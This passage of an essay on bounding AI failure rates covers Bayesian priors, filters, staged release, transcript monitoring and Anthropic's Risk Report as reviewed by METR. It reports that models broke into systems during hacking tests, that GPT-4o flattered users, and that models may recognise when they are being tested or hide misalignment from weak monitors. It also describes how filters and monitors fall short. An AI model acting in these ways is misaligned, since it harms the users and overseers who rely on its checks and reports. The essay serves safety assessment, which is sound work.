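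With this method, no amount of clean testing gives guaranteed confidence in a bound below ε, because the assessor has not specified how the belief is spread at or below ε, and all of it might sit at ε itself. An assessor who wants to claim a smaller bound, such as one failure in ten million, has to specify more of the prior.

Which prior is worst also depends on what the assessor wants to know. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that, for this reason, a naive attempt at caution can produce over-optimism. In the example above, the prior that is worst for confidence predicts an average of about 100 failures a day. Moving the doubtful 10% from just above 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises confidence in the bound to 96%, because a system with the higher failure rate is less likely to pass every test. But it also quadruples the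 expected number of failures to about 400 a day.

### Two hundred million miles of prior belief

Both papers by Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars, where a widely cited RAND Corporation study had used the classical calculation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a company needs about 275 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that its cars do no worse.

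If a company is 90% confident before any road test that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs only 69 million miles of testing. If it is 10% confident, it needs 476 million. The 90% prior alone reduces the requirement by 206 million miles, from 275 million, and if that confidence is wrong, the company will have tested far too little.

For cars, some of that 90% could come from ordinary engineering. Many designs include a separate safety system that stops the vehicle when something goes wrong. This system can be simple and work without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They can then find what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, had no safety faults after long use, and start from that fraction with some allowance for poor records.

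Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on a fall in the number of times a human driver has to take over from a self-driving car. A driver who has come to trust the car may intervene less often when it matters.

### Reasons to trust a language model before testing it

A language model contains no simple stopping system, so a developer has to get θ from another source, usually the record of its earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to such records. Under this rule, after five good models in a row, the next has an 86% chance of being good. If θ is 86% and ε and b are unchanged, the formula above gives 87% after 1,000 clean tests. An earlier model counts as good only if long use has shown that its failure rate is low, which few developers can document.

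The new model also has to resemble the old ones in relevant ways, and nobody has a good measure of that even for conventional software. The old models' record is some evidence about everyday failures, as OpenAI's comparison with its simulation showed, but it doesn't help predict a sudden jump like the one in extremist content. Even an excellent record can end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

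Limited capability is a much stronger ground where it applies. If a model can't carry out an attack, the assessor can put θ very high without knowing anything about the model's inclinations. This doesn't help with failures that take no skill, such as flattery or a wrong dose, and it stops applying once models become capable enough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged it likely that Mythos 5 could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied on the tests, trends and extra information from Anthropic.

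Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in February, when it argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that most of the relevant tests were saturated and that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

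Safeguards outside the model, such as filters on its replies, could also justify a low expected failure rate in use. If a filter stops 99% of the model's failures, a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.003%. This assumes that the filter misses failures at random. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program, hoping that one version would be right where another was wrong. The combination was more reliable than a single version, but much less so than if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. If a tenth of the model's failures come from requests that also defeat the filter completely, the bound falls only to about 0.03%.

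A safeguard also has to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, a lapse Anthropic itself disclosed. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An estimate of how well a filter works on the requests it checks would not have included this failure, so θ has to include the chance that the filter is off.

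British nuclear guidelines from around 1990 did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however strong the case for it, so plants needed separate protection as well. A cautious developer could similarly limit how safe it claims the model is on its own, and use separate safeguards too.

Inspecting a model's internals is, in principle, the most attractive source of further evidence, since it might reveal a dangerous tendency that no test has triggered. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program matches its specification, though Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. For systems built on machine learning, Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no one could yet prove the design correct, despite intense research. The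 work on importance sampling showed that methods can use a model's internal activity to find or measure failures, but finding failures is easier than establishing that none remain. A developer who wants to use a clean inspection as evidence of safety can test the inspection method as they would a test suite, by running it on models with planted flaws.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also gather evidence by releasing the model to a few people first. Their conversations serve as further tests, and because they are real use, they avoid most of the problems caused by artificial prompts and by models detecting that they are being tested.

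Suppose the developer follows its 1,000 clean tests with stages of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million real conversations, the last being a full day's use, and starts each stage only if the previous one had no failures. After the tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the first stage should produce at most about 30 failures. If it produces none, the bound drops to 0.027%, and the next stage should produce at most 27. The limit stays at about 27 for each later stage. If the developer had released the model to everyone right after the tests, the bound would have allowed 30,000 failures on the first day. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work that makes this reasoning rigorous for self-driving cars. The method is called "confidence bootstrapping", and it uses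 conservative Bayesian inference to make the prediction for each stage.

Early use is good evidence of safety only if the first users resemble the later ones, and volunteers and staff seldom do. Attackers may not turn up until the model is popular. Somebody also has to notice the failures, but the users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

Salako and Muhammad show that even careful records can mislead if they leave out detail. In their example, a monitor either approves a self-driving car's next move or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, it makes two needless interventions and misses two dangers. Many real logs would record only that there were four errors. Salako and Muhammad prove that an assessor who uses such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even while trying to be conservative. An assessor might be confident in the monitor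 because they believe it errs on the side of caution. Four needless interventions would fit that belief, while four missed dangers would count heavily against it, but a log with only the total would look the same in both cases. A developer who counts complaints about a chatbot without separating needless refusals from dangerous answers has the same gap in the evidence.

Failures in a staged release affect real people, which laboratory testing mostly avoids. This hardly matters when the failures are 27 wrong answers about homework. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, a small first stage only makes it less likely to happen early, and the failure that reveals the problem also causes the harm.

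A clean result loses value whenever the developer changes the model. If millions of clean conversations make it almost certain that the old version fails less than once in 10,000 times, and the developer is 95% sure that an update has made nothing worse, then in the worst case, confidence in the same bound for the new version is only 95%. Another 1,000 clean tests on the new version would raise it to 95.5%. More data on the old version can't help, because the doubt is about the update. Littlewood's stricter rule is to count only operation since the last fix. Salako and Muhammad mention newer methods that carry over some evidence from before a change, if the assessor can justify assumptions about improvement.

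In conventional engineering, small steps can justify such assumptions. Designers change one weak part at a time, test it and leave the product in service long enough to build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini say this works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. They add that in some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. It is hard to call any retraining of a language model a small step.

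Monitoring can search for failures that nobody noticed when they happened. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, Anthropic reported three of the four break-ins described earlier. That scan missed a batch of transcripts, and the fourth break-in turned up in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and no other incidents as severe.

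This is much better evidence than the first scan. The search found all four known incidents, which suggests that it works, but at the usual 95% confidence level this shows only that it catches at least 47% of such cases. Even that assumes the four are typical. They may have been easier to find than the rest, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

### A written case for low risk

In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a pass rate, it lets readers see which evidence the conclusion depends on most. Anthropic published an early argument of this kind in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially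 to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes much further. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining misalignment. It also argues that serious, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models had, and tests of their alignment. On each of these four grounds alone, it rates such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

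Four moderate arguments make a weaker combined case if they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong and they were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be only 0.16%. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models comes partly from the same sort of alignment tests that it used on the new ones. If those tests miss some kind of misalignment, they could have missed it every time, and the chance that all four arguments are wrong might be closer to one in five. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about combining evidence even for conventional software, which is an easier case. They calculated that a good track record followed by a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

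In October, outside reviewers from METR examined this part of Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

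The reviewers thought that a riskier set of models might well have produced much the same reassuring findings, so, in the terms used for test suites, the likelihood ratio was low. They agreed with the conclusion because the limits on what the models could do gave them a favourable prior. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

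Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Limited capability is a legitimate reason to think a model safe, and the company put it first among its own claims. Its report also lists the ways the company could be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes. The company also does not seem to have fixed its conclusion in advance. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the hacking incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic judges the incidents misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise they had been set, never tried to hide what they did, and would be unlikely to act this way in ordinary use.

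The argument gets weaker with each more capable model. In November, a second review with far more access to internal data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind this. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says it could share its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers.
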